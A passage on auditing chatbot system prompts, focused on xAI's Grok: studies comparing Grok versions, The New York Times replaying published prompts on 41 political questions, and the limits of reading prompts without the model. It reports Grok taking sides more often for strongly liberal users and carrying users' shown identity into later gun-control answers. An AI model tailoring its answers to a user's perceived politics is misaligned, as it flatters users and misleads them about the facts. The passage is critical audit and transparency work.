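The same prompts can also have different effects on different versions of a commercial chatbot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collected the same conversations about abortion from Grok 3 in February 2026 and from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the opening question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of users who came across as strongly liberal. Of the systems tested, only Grok gave later answers about gun control that followed the identity users had shown when discussing abortion.

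### What readable prompts are good for

Reading a prompt is still useful. A reader can catch instructions that name the behaviour they produce, like the one about South Africa, before anyone runs the model. Reading also suggests what to test. Willison reasonably suspected the line about politically incorrect claims, and with access to the full prompt and the model he could have tested his suspicion in an afternoon.

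Because prompts are easy to edit, xAI could remove the outdated instructions without retraining Grok and add a line about its surname within days. But a careless change reaches every user just as quickly.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the incident in May 2025, which let outsiders run their own experiments. The Decoder reports that The New York Times then ran Grok with the prompts from different dates and asked each version the same 41 political questions. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

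One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer with the prompt from May, but named the left with the one from 6 July, which told it to be politically incorrect. A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the 41 questions. That comparison in effect ablates the whole prompt, and it is good evidence that xAI's instructions caused much of the slant. It can't show how much each line contributed, and the reconstruction was only as complete as the published prompts.

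This kind of check depends on companies publishing the prompts they actually use. Willison recommended that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because its manual process had missed the most important lines. Elsewhere, users usually can't see the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that companies can change it at any time without users noticing, and that users may then mistake the effects of a prompt for properties of the model.

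A published prompt is also of limited use without the model it was written for. Grok 3, the model behind the posts of July 2025, is no longer available to query, so outsiders can read the lines that xAI blamed but can't run the model with them and count the bad replies.
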